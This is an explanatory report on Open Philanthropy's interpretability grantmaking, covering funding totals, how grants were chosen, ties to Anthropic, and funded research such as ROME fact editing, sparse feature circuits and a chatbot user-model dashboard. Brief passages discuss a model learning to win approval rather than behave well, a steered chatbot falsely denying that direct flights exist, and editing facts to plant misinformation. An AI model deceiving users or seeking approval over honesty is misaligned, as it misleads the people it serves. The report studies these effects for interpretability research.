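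A much bigger gap in both totals is the money Coefficient Giving awarded through its 2025 call, which also invited research on model internals. The organisation made more than 200 technical safety grants that year, but the two tables above include only the Stanford gift and the Timaeus money. Both totals are therefore better estimates of spending up to early 2025 than of spending since 2021.

### Barnes's count of technical safety funding

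In October 2024, Thomas Barnes spent a few hours sorting Open Philanthropy's public grants database to see what kinds of AI safety work it was funding. He took the grants filed under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", separated policy from technical work, and assigned each technical grant to a topic, mostly going by its name. He warned that he had certainly made some mistakes.

Barnes found $28 million of technical safety grants for 2024. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI systems can do, made up 68% of that, or about $19 million. Most of the $19 million was related to a separate call for benchmarks of language models. The remaining $9 million covered interpretability, robustness, forecasting, training new researchers and all other technical safety work.

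He also calculated that spending excluding evaluations and benchmarks fell from $62,089,504 in 2022 to $43,417,089 in 2023, and he projected $10,808,390 for all of 2024, a drop of 83% in two years. He worried that evaluations would help people recognize when a dangerous system had arrived but wouldn't prevent anyone from building it. He classed interpretability, among other approaches, as direct work on making systems safer.

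Barnes's figure combined many topics, so the fall doesn't show that funding for interpretability fell by 83%. Bau's laboratory received its largest grant in the year when the total was lowest. Yearly totals also exaggerate changes in the amount of research under way, because the database lists the full value of a grant under the year it was awarded. The April 2022 awards, which by default paid for two years of work, made up roughly a quarter of the 2022 figure. A laboratory could still have been spending one of those grants in early 2024, though the grant added nothing to that year's total.

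### Why the funder's own figure for 2024 is higher

Coefficient Giving's total for technical AI safety in 2024 is $46 million, $18 million more than Barnes found. Part of the gap is because he published in October, whereas the organisation's figure covers the full year. If grants had continued at the same rate, his $28 million would have become about $34 million by the end of the year, which leaves about $12 million unexplained.

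The database is also an incomplete record of the organisation's spending. Open Philanthropy published principles for deciding which grants to include, and some entries changed long after the award, as happened with the 2021 call. Barnes's count covers only what the database listed when he checked it.

The two counts also used different categories. Coefficient Giving added up what its technical AI safety team gave, while Barnes guessed from labels and names which grants were technical. His method could miss relevant work filed elsewhere. In early 2025, for instance, Open Philanthropy listed an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for "AI Safety Research" under "Global Catastrophic Risks", so someone repeating his method would not have found it. Neither Barnes nor Coefficient Giving has publicly reconciled the two counts, so it's unclear how much of the remaining $12 million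 each of these causes explains.

| Year | Barnes: technical safety, excluding evaluations and benchmarks | Coefficient Giving: all technical safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million | – |
| 2023 | $43.4 million | – |
| 2024 | $10.8 million (projected) | $46 million |
| 2025 | – | $157 million |

Funding probably fell between 2022 and 2024, because Coefficient Giving's figure for 2024 is lower than Barnes's figure for 2022 even though only the 2024 figure includes evaluations. The size of the decline is much less certain, because the two figures rely on different people's categories.

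The decline also didn't last, and Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical safety funding in 2025 after what its chief executive called a "slow start". He wrote that better AI systems had made experimental safety research more tractable, and that a lack of money and talent was now holding the field back more than a lack of good research directions. The team responded with the 2025 call and a new approval process that let it move faster.

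MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a research fellowship with the team, gives a similar figure for the team's 2025 grants, more than $150 million. This is weak confirmation, because the number probably came from the team itself.

### Was it a sustained bet?

Open Philanthropy made at least one award for interpretability in every year from 2022 to 2025. Bau's laboratory received four between April 2022 and May 2024, the last of which was for two years and would support his group until about May 2026. EleutherAI's grant was for four years. Funding on these terms lets researchers plan long projects, and the renewals suggest that Open Philanthropy remained interested after the first call.

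Interpretability funding was small compared with the rest of the portfolio. The two grants in the table with 2024 dates total $1,832,017, or 4% of the $46 million that Coefficient Giving reports for that year. Even if every grant without an exact date were from 2024, the share would be 14%. By Barnes's count, evaluations and benchmarks received more in the first ten months of 2024 than interpretability, broadly defined, received over the whole period.

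Interpretability received a modest total because Open Philanthropy made few interpretability grants. Of 25 AI grants that it listed together in early 2025, only the Timaeus award clearly belongs in either total. The individual grants weren't unusually small. The twelve in the table average about $675,000, while the average for all technical safety grants in 2025 was at most $785,000 ($157 million divided by 200).

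Funding for interpretability may have changed later that year. If interpretability had kept a 4% share of technical safety funding, it would have received about $6 million in 2025, nearly half the broad total for all previous years. The call could also have pushed the share well above 4%. Nobody has published a breakdown of the $157 million by research area.

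## Who decided which interpretability grants to make, and on what grounds?

A few staff members chose most of Open Philanthropy's interpretability grants. The technical AI safety team had tripled in size within a year by November 2025, but it still had only three people who investigated grants, according to *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) by Jake Mendel, one of the three. Senior leaders normally had to approve a grant, but they often deferred to the staff who knew the field.

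### From first conversation to payment

Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the usual steps. An investigator finds a possible grantee, talks with them, and writes a short note to check that senior colleagues are interested. A full investigation typically takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The investigator then sends a longer write-up to a manager and to senior leadership, who often decide within two weeks. An outside body such as the Good Ventures Foundation then does its own legal checks and pays the grant.

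The outside body almost never refuses a grant that leadership has conditionally approved. More than 99.5% of these grants have received money, and in most of the other cases the grantee asked to cancel or postpone. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* describes an unnamed private donor who works with the staff on AI safety and personally picks grants one at a time.

Staff can skip some of these steps. People who answer a public call may go straight to the approval stage, and some senior staff have a small budget for "discretionary" grants that need much less review. In an earlier account, Open Philanthropy said it capped these at 10% of a programme officer's grantmaking.

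For its 2021 call, Open Philanthropy planned to review proposals in two rounds, interview some applicants, and decide about ten weeks after the deadline. It advised applicants to spend most of their proposal on the planned steps and the result they hoped for, but said it would critically examine their explanation of how the work would reduce risk. It ruled out renewals, though it might invite people who did outstanding work to apply for larger grants. David Bau's laboratory received its next grant seven months after the first awards, when only one six-monthly progress report had come due, so his track record and new plans probably influenced the decision more than the first grant's results did.

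### Betting on a few large successes

Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* compares two hypothetical grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Since 10% of 5,000 is also 500, the organisation regards the two as equally promising. In the original 2016 version, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the possible benefit was large enough.

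Staff judge individual grants, as well as whole causes, by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. They also look for people with strong track records and consider how much harm a project could do if badly misguided. They don't require strong evidence or agreement among experts, because that would rule out most new ideas. Interpretability suited this approach in 2021. It could help prevent a catastrophe if Olah was right, but its tractability was largely a guess because nobody had yet fully explained any network of interest.

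Coefficient Giving expects some of its grants to achieve nothing and a few to do a disproportionate share of the good, which makes its record hard to judge. If each of the twelve named interpretability grants had an independent 10% chance of an important success, the chance that all twelve would fail would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. In practice it would be higher, because most of the grants will fail if nobody can work out what large networks are doing. So neither twelve failures nor a single success would show whether the staff had chosen well.

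Forecasts would be a better test. If an investigator gave each of 20 grants a 30% chance of success, about six should succeed, and one or 15 successes would suggest poor judgment. Coefficient Giving says its investigators forecast the odds of success and track the results. But the public pages for the grants to Leap Labs, Neel Nanda and Atticus Geiger's group contain no forecasts or reviewers' scores.

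### Short pages, private reasons

From 2012 to mid-2025, Open Philanthropy published a page for most of its grants that briefly described the grantee's work, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. The organization now relies on database entries, some of which cover several similar grants. Open Philanthropy's page on Nanda gives the amount, purpose and focus area, but doesn't explain why the organization chose him over anyone else.

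Open Philanthropy gives more detail on its Leap Labs page, where it says it made the grant "primarily based on the recommendation of an external technical advisor". It doesn't name the adviser or summarise the advice, so an outsider can't tell how much the adviser knew about the work or whether they had any connection to Leap Labs.

Fuller reasons were probably written down but not published. Investigators use a standard template to write up each grant for their colleagues. Recipients from the 2021 call also had to submit progress reports and a final report, although Coefficient Giving doesn't require formal written reports by default. The call didn't promise to share these reports outside the organisation.

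Open Philanthropy was much more open about its general views on AI. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith describes the research team he led there, which published long reports on when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The team wanted a thoughtful reader to be able to follow the argument and find its mistakes without having to trust the staff. Readers can use these reports to check why Open Philanthropy worried about AI, but not why it chose Leap Labs.

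### The people behind the two calls

Olah wrote in his text for Beckstead and Bergal's 2021 call that he expected most good proposals to resemble his own work on circuits, though he was open to other ideas. Paul Christiano, who commented publicly on the text, also had ties to Open Philanthropy. He had advised it on technical questions for years and is married to Ajeya Cotra, who later led its technical AI safety grantmaking.

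By 2025, the organisation had more technical expertise of its own. Jake Mendel, Max Nadeau and Peter Favaloro wrote the guide to the research areas in that year's call, after the organisation had consulted its technical advisers. Mendel studied physics and mathematics at Cambridge and worked on interpretability at Apollo Research before joining in November 2024, according to his Open Philanthropy staff page. Nadeau had researched interpretability and ways to make machine learning systems more robust.

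The team also takes on junior grantmakers through MATS, a research training programme. MATS says these fellows may help lead investigations, interview outside experts, and draft part of a future call for proposals under a staff member's guidance.

### Mendel on what a grantmaker influences

Mendel wrote his post to recruit more grantmakers. He spent most of his time trying to get better proposals by writing calls for proposals, suggesting safety projects to promising researchers, and encouraging applicants to be more ambitious. He disagreed that the job consists of sorting a pile of applications in which the excellent ones are obvious and only the borderline ones require judgment.

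Mendel's main example is from formal software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should. Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 to pay for computing. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million to try to found something more ambitious, and they eventually started a company called Theorem. Mendel reports that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. This is good evidence that a grantmaker can change what people attempt, but weaker evidence about safety, because the successes he lists are a place at the start-up programme YC and a high valuation from investors.

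The chief executive attributed the growth in technical safety funding in 2025 to changes in the research field. Mendel added a second cause, the supply of grantmakers. The team's three investigators averaged over 65 grants each that year, more than one a week. Mendel thought tripling the staff had roughly tripled the number of grants without lowering their impact per dollar, but this is the team's judgment of its own work.

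Hiring grantmakers is difficult because the job suits people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. AI companies also compete for them. Coefficient Giving's chief executive wrote that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a company, and considered that work about as useful as grantmaking.

### Do grantmakers favour the field they come from?

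In its 2025 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy described its research areas as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said they weren't meant as a list of the most important ones.

A colleague commented on Mendel's post that without him, the grants in interpretability and theory would have been "fewer in number and less impactful". Mendel's sections of the call attracted better proposals, and he could assess them faster and was more comfortable defending them. Mendel says he was the only candidate still under consideration when he received his offer. If he had declined, interpretability would probably have received less money in 2025, even though the research would have been just as promising.

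The colleague saw this as a reason to hire specialists in other neglected areas. That makes sense, because a grantmaker who doesn't understand a field can't tell good proposals from bad ones, and will probably fund less of it or fund it badly. But until those specialists are hired, how much funding each field gets depends partly on who happened to take the job.

Working in a field doesn't always make people generous towards it, though, since they may know its weaknesses better than an outsider does. In the call that Mendel helped write, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that interpretability had found few practical uses, and marked only one of the seven topics on model transparency as a favourite.

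Another commenter on the post had nearly the opposite worry, that most of the organisation's grantmakers lacked a good understanding of the hardest parts of alignment. The commenter thought Mendel did have "a fair amount of the picture", and proposed regranting, in which experienced researchers would keep their jobs and distribute some of the money themselves. In his 2026 letter, the chief executive was unenthusiastic about regranting in general. He doubted that moving grantmakers from his payroll to a grantee's would save much, though he was willing to do it where there was a distinctive case. His argument was about efficiency rather than the lack of knowledge that worried the commenter. Regranting would bring in more expertise, but it wouldn't remove favouritism, since researchers have favourite fields too.

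### Ties to Anthropic

Anthropic would benefit if more people studied interpretability, because it could use their results and hire people trained with the grants. Olah therefore had a possible conflict of interest in writing the 2021 text, even if he wrote what he believed. Beckstead and Bergal's introduction to the text credits him by name but doesn't mention his employer.

Open Philanthropy also had family and financial ties to Anthropic through Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the funder when the call came out. Fortune (2025) reports that he once roomed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Karnofsky has said publicly that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns significant equity in the company and has pledged 80% of it to charity, though the pledge isn't legally binding. He has declined to say how much she owns. He accepted that the conflict might affect his views and said he often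 disclosed it at the start of meetings.

None of the twelve named interpretability grants went to Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's updated list of awards from the 2021 call gives a university for every interpretability recipient it names. So there is no sign in these awards that Open Philanthropy used interpretability grants to pay a company in which a leader's family had a stake. Staff who knew and respected people at Anthropic may still have found its favourite research more convincing than they otherwise would have. The list of recipients doesn't show whether they did, because grants to universities could also support that research.

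Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires grant investigators to list relevant relationships and financial interests, including relatives, close friends and former employers, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then recommends a remedy, from telling the other approvers about the conflict to removing the investigator from the case. The policy also bans staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list.

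These rules are sensible, but the organisation applies the remedies internally, so a reader of the 2021 call can't tell whether Karnofsky helped approve the interpretability awards or recused himself. Staff do sometimes disclose ties voluntarily. In his 2026 letter, the chief executive mentioned that his wife had joined MATS, a grantee, as a research manager.

People have also moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Carlsmith followed Karnofsky there in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Carlsmith took seriously the complaint that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, and accepted that he was adding to the problem. He also acknowledged that a salary and shares could distort his views, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave. His move shows how closely the two organisations are connected, but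 it is little evidence of how Open Philanthropy chose interpretability grants, because his job there was research.

The financial connection may become more direct. Anthropic employees have said they will give away billions of dollars, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* names Coefficient Giving as one possible recipient of significant sums. If that money comes as Anthropic shares or depends on their price, Coefficient Giving's budget for judging safety research will rise and fall with the value of a company that does the same research.

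## What did the funded research groups find and build?

Three academic groups funded by Open Philanthropy have published interpretability results in enough detail to judge. David Bau's lab at Northeastern University looked for the parts of a language model that recall facts, and later for circuits that a person can understand. Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas's group at Harvard studied what a chatbot represents about its user. Atticus Geiger and his collaborators worked on how to test whether an explanation of a network is correct. Most of these results date from before 2025, and the models studied were small by current standards.

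### Where does a language model keep a fact?

A good language model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, tried to find the part of the network that supplies the city. They worked mainly on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. In each layer of such a model, attention copies information from earlier word fragments to later ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network of ordinary neurons, then processes each fragment separately.

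Their method, causal tracing, runs the model on the same prompt three times:

1. The model runs normally, and the researchers save all its activations.
2. They add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", so the model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. They keep the noise but restore the saved activations at one layer and one word fragment, then let the rest of the computation continue from there.

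If "Seattle" becomes likely again in the third run, the restored activations carried information the model needed. The researchers repeat this run for every layer and every position in the prompt.

Across 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring layer 15 at the last fragment of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the loss. Most of this came from the MLPs, which recovered up to 6.6 points there, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject as the model finishes reading its name, and that attention later carries the facts to the end of the prompt.

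They tested this by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME, changes one weight matrix, *W*, inside a single MLP. It treats the matrix as a lookup table, in which multiplying *W* by a vector for the subject (the key, *k*) gives a vector for what the model recalls about it (the value, *v*). To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers work out its key, *k*\*, and search for a value, *v*\*, that makes the model answer "Paris". They then replace *W* with:

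*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The new matrix turns *k*\* into exactly *v*\*. The matrix *C*, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which keys are common, and including it reduces the damage to other facts. In the simplest case, *C* has no effect and *k*\* is (1, 0). A subject with the key (0, 1) then keeps its old value, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) receives 60% of the change. So an edit can also change the values of subjects with similar keys, much as overlapping features interfere with each other in superposition.

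To measure the spillover, the researchers compiled 21,919 false statements and tested 7,500 of them as edits to GPT-2 XL. They checked whether the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one, whether it still did when they rephrased the prompt, and whether it still gave the right answer for similar subjects.

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Also when rephrased | Similar subjects still right |
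|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

In one test, researchers used ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, to change the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan as a physicist. After the same edit with either of two rival methods, the model described Millikan as a medical scientist too.

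ROME's edits are impressive, but they are weaker evidence about where the model stored the original fact. Fine-tuning one layer also installed the new answer every time, and a researcher can write a fact into a place where the model didn't store the old one. Stronger evidence is that ROME worked best in the middle layers at the last fragment of the subject's name, the same location that causal tracing had identified. Even there, Meng and colleagues suspected that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well, so they had found a range of layers rather than an exact location.

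"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" does not present ROME as a practical way to update a model. ROME edits one fact at a time, and only in one direction. After an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris, the model may still name it as Seattle's best-known landmark. The paper also warns that people could use direct editing to plant misinformation.

Other researchers also used the method. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied it to a language model that isn't a transformer. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested ROME and three of its successors in a toy model with two layers. The "shattering" in the title is the damage that editing does to a model's other knowledge. Causal tracing again gave more weight to the earlier MLP, as in the original finding, although a two-layer model provides little evidence about one with 48 layers.

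### Circuits that a person can read

Causal tracing shows which component matters, but not what the numbers inside it mean. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a later paper from Bau's laboratory, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) criticised earlier work, including ROME, for this limitation. An entire MLP does many unrelated things, so knowing that it contributes to a behaviour is of little use to an engineer. Marks and colleagues built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which are easier to interpret than neurons.

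Their model was Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters. To find the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects, they compared pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". For each feature, they wanted to know how much the model's preference for "are" over "is" would change if the feature took its value from the other prompt. Running the model separately for every feature would take too long, so they estimated the answer:

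effect ≈ (change in the preference per unit of the feature) × (change in the feature)

If raising a feature by one unit raises the preference by 0.5, and the feature goes from 1 in one prompt to 3 in the other, its estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 = 1. One backward pass through the network gives this rate of 0.5 per unit, and the rates for all the other features, at once. The rate can change as the feature goes from 1 to 3, so the researchers used a slower version that averages it over ten points. They kept the features with the largest effects and estimated the connections between them in a similar way.

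Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on these sentences, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But this comparison overstates the features' advantage, because some of the nodes are "error terms", which contain everything a sparse autoencoder failed to capture. Marks and colleagues say that these can't fairly be compared with neurons, and removing some of them damaged the model badly. To get a circuit small enough to label by hand, for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", the researchers ended up with 86 nodes that accounted for only 21% of the model's performance. The labelled circuit follows a sensible procedure, in which some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the clause about the managers begins, and others promote the matching verb.

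### Removing an unwanted cue

The same paper contains an experiment closer to what Olah wanted from an auditor. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier could therefore score perfectly by learning either profession or gender, and no test drawn from this data could show which it had learned.

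Their procedure, SHIFT, first finds the circuit behind the classifier's decisions, which here contained 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that most strongly activated each feature and at the words the feature made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to a person's profession, such as those that promote language associated with women, and switched them off. In an optional further step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased data with those features still off. They then tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

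| Classifier | Correct on profession | Agrees with gender | Correct on profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If a profession classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time. SHIFT brought the classifier close to that, and with retraining it performed about as well as one trained on balanced data. The researchers couldn't do the same with neurons because they found almost none interpretable. Even when they used the balanced data to pick 55 neurons to switch off, the classifier was right about profession only 75.5% of the time.

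Marks and colleagues connect this to AI safety by noting that training on human feedback may have the same flaw. If the people giving feedback approve of exactly the behaviour that is good, no one can tell from the data whether a model has learned to behave well or to win approval. SHIFT would let a person remove approval-seeking from the model without first finding a case where approved behaviour and good behaviour differ.

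The experiment supports this possibility, but it was an easy case. The researchers knew that gender was the cue to look for, although the procedure doesn't require that knowledge, and features about gender are easy to recognise as irrelevant to a job. SHIFT doesn't resolve Segerie's objection that dangerous abilities may consist of individually harmless features, but it partly meets Casper's demand for tests with a known right answer.

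The laboratory also automated the search. It grouped similar predictions to find thousands of behaviours and produced circuits for them, but how to judge so many circuits remained an open problem. The July 2026 survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* still presents SHIFT as a way for a person to correct a model's reasoning. Its example is again a classifier that relies on gender to guess a profession, and it adds no new test.

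### A chatbot's picture of its user

People who chat with a language model can't see what it has inferred about them. Chen, Wu and colleagues built a display at Harvard that shows users these inferences (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). They looked for representations of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters.

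The researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection existed, so they had language models play the users and generated 13,900 conversations. To read an attribute, they added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to the end of the conversation and trained a linear probe on the activations at the end of that sentence. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on conversations not used in training.

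The researchers trained a second set of probes on the activations at the end of the user's last message. To steer the model, they added a multiple of a probe's direction to the activations in ten of the model's layers while it wrote its answer. For each attribute, they asked 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They produced two answers to each question, one steered towards each of two contrasting groups, and asked GPT-4 which answer was meant for which group.

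GPT-4 matched the answers correctly 93% to 100% of the time. When the researchers steered with the probes they had trained for reading, GPT-4 was correct only 80% to 93% of the time, although those probes were slightly better at identifying the user's attributes. So the direction that best detects an attribute isn't necessarily the best for changing how the model responds to it.

In one worrying result, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about travel to Hawaii. After the researchers steered it towards representing the user as having low socioeconomic status, it said that no direct flights were available. This resembles deception in Olah's weak sense, but the researchers didn't check whether the steered model still represented the direct flights as existing, and steering may simply have changed that representation.

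The dashboard, TalkTuner, shows the four attributes beside the conversation, with the model's confidence in each as a percentage. Users can change the attributes and get a new answer. Nineteen people tried it. After six turns, it identified their age, gender and education correctly 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, it was correct more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

The model suggested dresses to one man while the dashboard listed him as a woman. Chen and colleagues repeatedly saw the dashboard's errors match the model's in this way, which suggests that the probe was reading something the model actually used. A probe that was merely good at guessing gender from users' messages would have no particular reason to make the same errors as the model.

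Nearly half the participants used the controls to find biased answers. One asked for a 10-day Maldives itinerary, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot planned only eight days. A woman found that she got better answers when she set her gender to male. Most participants wanted to see what the model assumed about them, but five found it uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. The sample was small and highly educated, and the researchers tested only one chatbot.

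The dashboard covers only part of what Open Philanthropy funded the Harvard group to study. It shows four demographic labels for the user, but not the model's representation of what the user believes, which a model would need to mislead someone deliberately. It also doesn't show the model's representation of itself.

### How can anyone tell that an explanation is right?

Suppose a network adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. A researcher thinks it first computes *x* + *y*, stores the result at some location in a middle layer, and then adds *z*. Even if a probe can read *x* + *y* there, the network may never use that value.

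In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues used a stricter test called the interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues had introduced in 2020. To test whether a network that adds three numbers stores the sum of the first two at a particular location, a researcher runs it on (4, 5, 6) and saves the activations there. She then runs it on (1, 2, 3), but replaces the activations at that location with the saved ones. If she is right about the location, the network should add 9 (4 + 5) to the 3 from its current input and output 12, rather than 6 or 15, the sums of the two inputs.

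One swap isn't enough to prove her right, as the table shows by adding another, this time from (4, 5, 9).

| What the location supplies to the rest of the network | Output after swap from (4, 5, 6) | Output after swap from (4, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 12 | 12 |
| *y* + *z* | 12 | 15 |
| *x* only | 9 | 9 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

A network that stores *y* + *z* would also pass the first swap, since 1 + 5 + 6 is 12, but it would fail the second. If each number is a digit from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million possible pairs to swap between. The researcher's algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if both give the same output after every possible swap, at every location she has assigned a role. This means the algorithm is a simpler description of the network that responds to changes in the same way.

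Real networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report a score:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where the two outputs agree ÷ all swaps tested

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network over the swaps tested if it scores 100%, and an approximate one if it scores lower. A score of 95% doesn't show whether the failures are random or occur on exactly the unusual inputs a safety auditor would care about, which is the worry Hendrycks and Hiscott raised about rare cases. But the test does show how often an explanation fails, unlike a plausible story about a neuron.

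In their own case study, Geiger and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences were full of words like "every", "no" and "not". A classifier based on BERT, a language model from Google, got 88% right, while an older kind of network got 46%. The researchers swapped activations and found that the BERT classifier partly followed the step-by-step logical procedure they had proposed, while the older network didn't follow it at all.

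This version of the test assumes that each quantity has its own set of neurons, which fails under superposition because the same neurons can carry several quantities. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two neurons store two inputs, each either 0 or 1, along axes tilted by 20 degrees. If the inputs are (1, 0) and a researcher swaps in only the first neuron's activation from a run on (0, 1), the pair of neurons then represents inputs of about 0.44 and −0.20, which could never occur. To change just one input, she has to rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, swap one coordinate, and rotate them forward again.

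In a trained network nobody knows the angle in advance, so the researchers used an optimisation procedure to search for the rotation that makes the swaps work. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) used this approach on Alpaca, a language model that follows instructions. The search makes the test more practical, but a high score means only that some rotation fits the proposed algorithm, so researchers need to check that rotation on swaps not used in the search.

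Geiger and colleagues also showed that many existing methods, including causal tracing, steering and sparse autoencoders, are special cases of the same theory. The third run in Meng's experiment, for example, is an interchange intervention that copies activations from a clean prompt into a noisy one. The theory gives researchers a common way to describe how accurate each other's explanations are, but somebody still has to propose an algorithm before they can test it. This is a serious limitation when looking for problems that nobody has anticipated. Marks and colleagues designed their sparse feature circuits partly to avoid the need to propose an algorithm first.

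Geiger has continued to study how language models compute. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists his 2025 paper with Yoav Gur-Arieh and Mor Geva on how models retrieve items that belong together in a text.

### Open tools

All of these experiments require access to a model's activations, which is difficult to get for large models. Companies keep the weights of their best models secret, and few universities can run the biggest open ones. A model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory on specialised chips. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) examined 184 interpretability papers. Although better open models existed, 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023 were about models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing gets 25%.

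Bau's laboratory built two tools to close this gap. NNsight is a free programming library in which a researcher describes an experiment on a model's internals, such as reading or replacing an activation. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs the experiment on a shared computer that already has the model loaded. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 10 as it processes "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". Adding one short instruction to the code sends the experiment to NDIF, so the researcher doesn't have to download the model.

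NDIF can host models as large as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and run several people's experiments on one copy. It is for academic researchers who lack the chips or engineering help to run such models themselves. They can't use it to study a model whose owner won't release the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit a US National Science Foundation award for the work.

TransformerLens, by Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom, is an older library that loads open language models with built-in access points, so a researcher can read or change any activation. It suits people working on smaller models on their own machines. The published description of Open Philanthropy's grant to Nanda doesn't show whether any of the money was spent on software.

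Circuit-tracing software draws a graph of the features that led a model to its answer on a single prompt, roughly as Marks and colleagues did for a set of sentences. Arb Research lists the open release of these tools, by Michael Hanna and others, among Anthropic's work for 2025, so Anthropic gave outsiders a research method it had developed for itself. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry in its review, which Coefficient Giving paid for.

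Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up a model's features, see the text that activates them, and explore circuit graphs without writing code. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, makes tools for auditing AI systems. Its Monitor tool, which is similar to the Harvard dashboard, shows which concepts are active inside a model as it answers and lets the user turn them up or down. Its black-box tool, Docent, searches long records of AI agents' actions for signs of odd behaviour. Neither Neuronpedia nor Transluce appears in the list of twelve named interpretability grants, though that list is far from complete for 2025.

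### Which results did Open Philanthropy pay for?

A laboratory that received a grant from Open Philanthropy may have published work that the grant didn't pay for. The acknowledgements in its papers give a better idea of which work the grant supported.

| Work | Open Philanthropy's part | Other funders named |
|---|---|---|
| Locating and editing facts (2022) | Grant to Meng, Bau and Belinkov | US defence research agency DARPA, Israel Science Foundation, Azrieli Foundation |
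| Sparse feature circuits and SHIFT (2024) | Grant to Marks, and a joint grant to Bau and Belinkov | Manifund, US National Science Foundation, Israel Science Foundation, Azrieli Foundation, a Zuckerman fellowship |
| Harvard dashboard (2024) | "Additional support" | OpenAI, two Harvard institutes, Effective Ventures Foundation, Effektiv Spenden Schweiz |
| NNsight and NDIF (2024) | Funded laboratory | US National Science Foundation |
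| Causal abstraction (2021 and 2023) | Began before the grant to Geiger's group | – |

The link to the funding is clearest for the paper on sparse feature circuits. Open Philanthropy paid for Sam Marks's position in Bau's laboratory in September 2023, and the paper appeared six months later with Marks as one of two lead authors.

The ROME paper also acknowledges Open Philanthropy, but its first version came out in February 2022, before Open Philanthropy announced the awards from its 2021 call in April. The main idea was already public by then, which probably made Bau's laboratory an easy choice. The grant may have paid for revisions and follow-up work.

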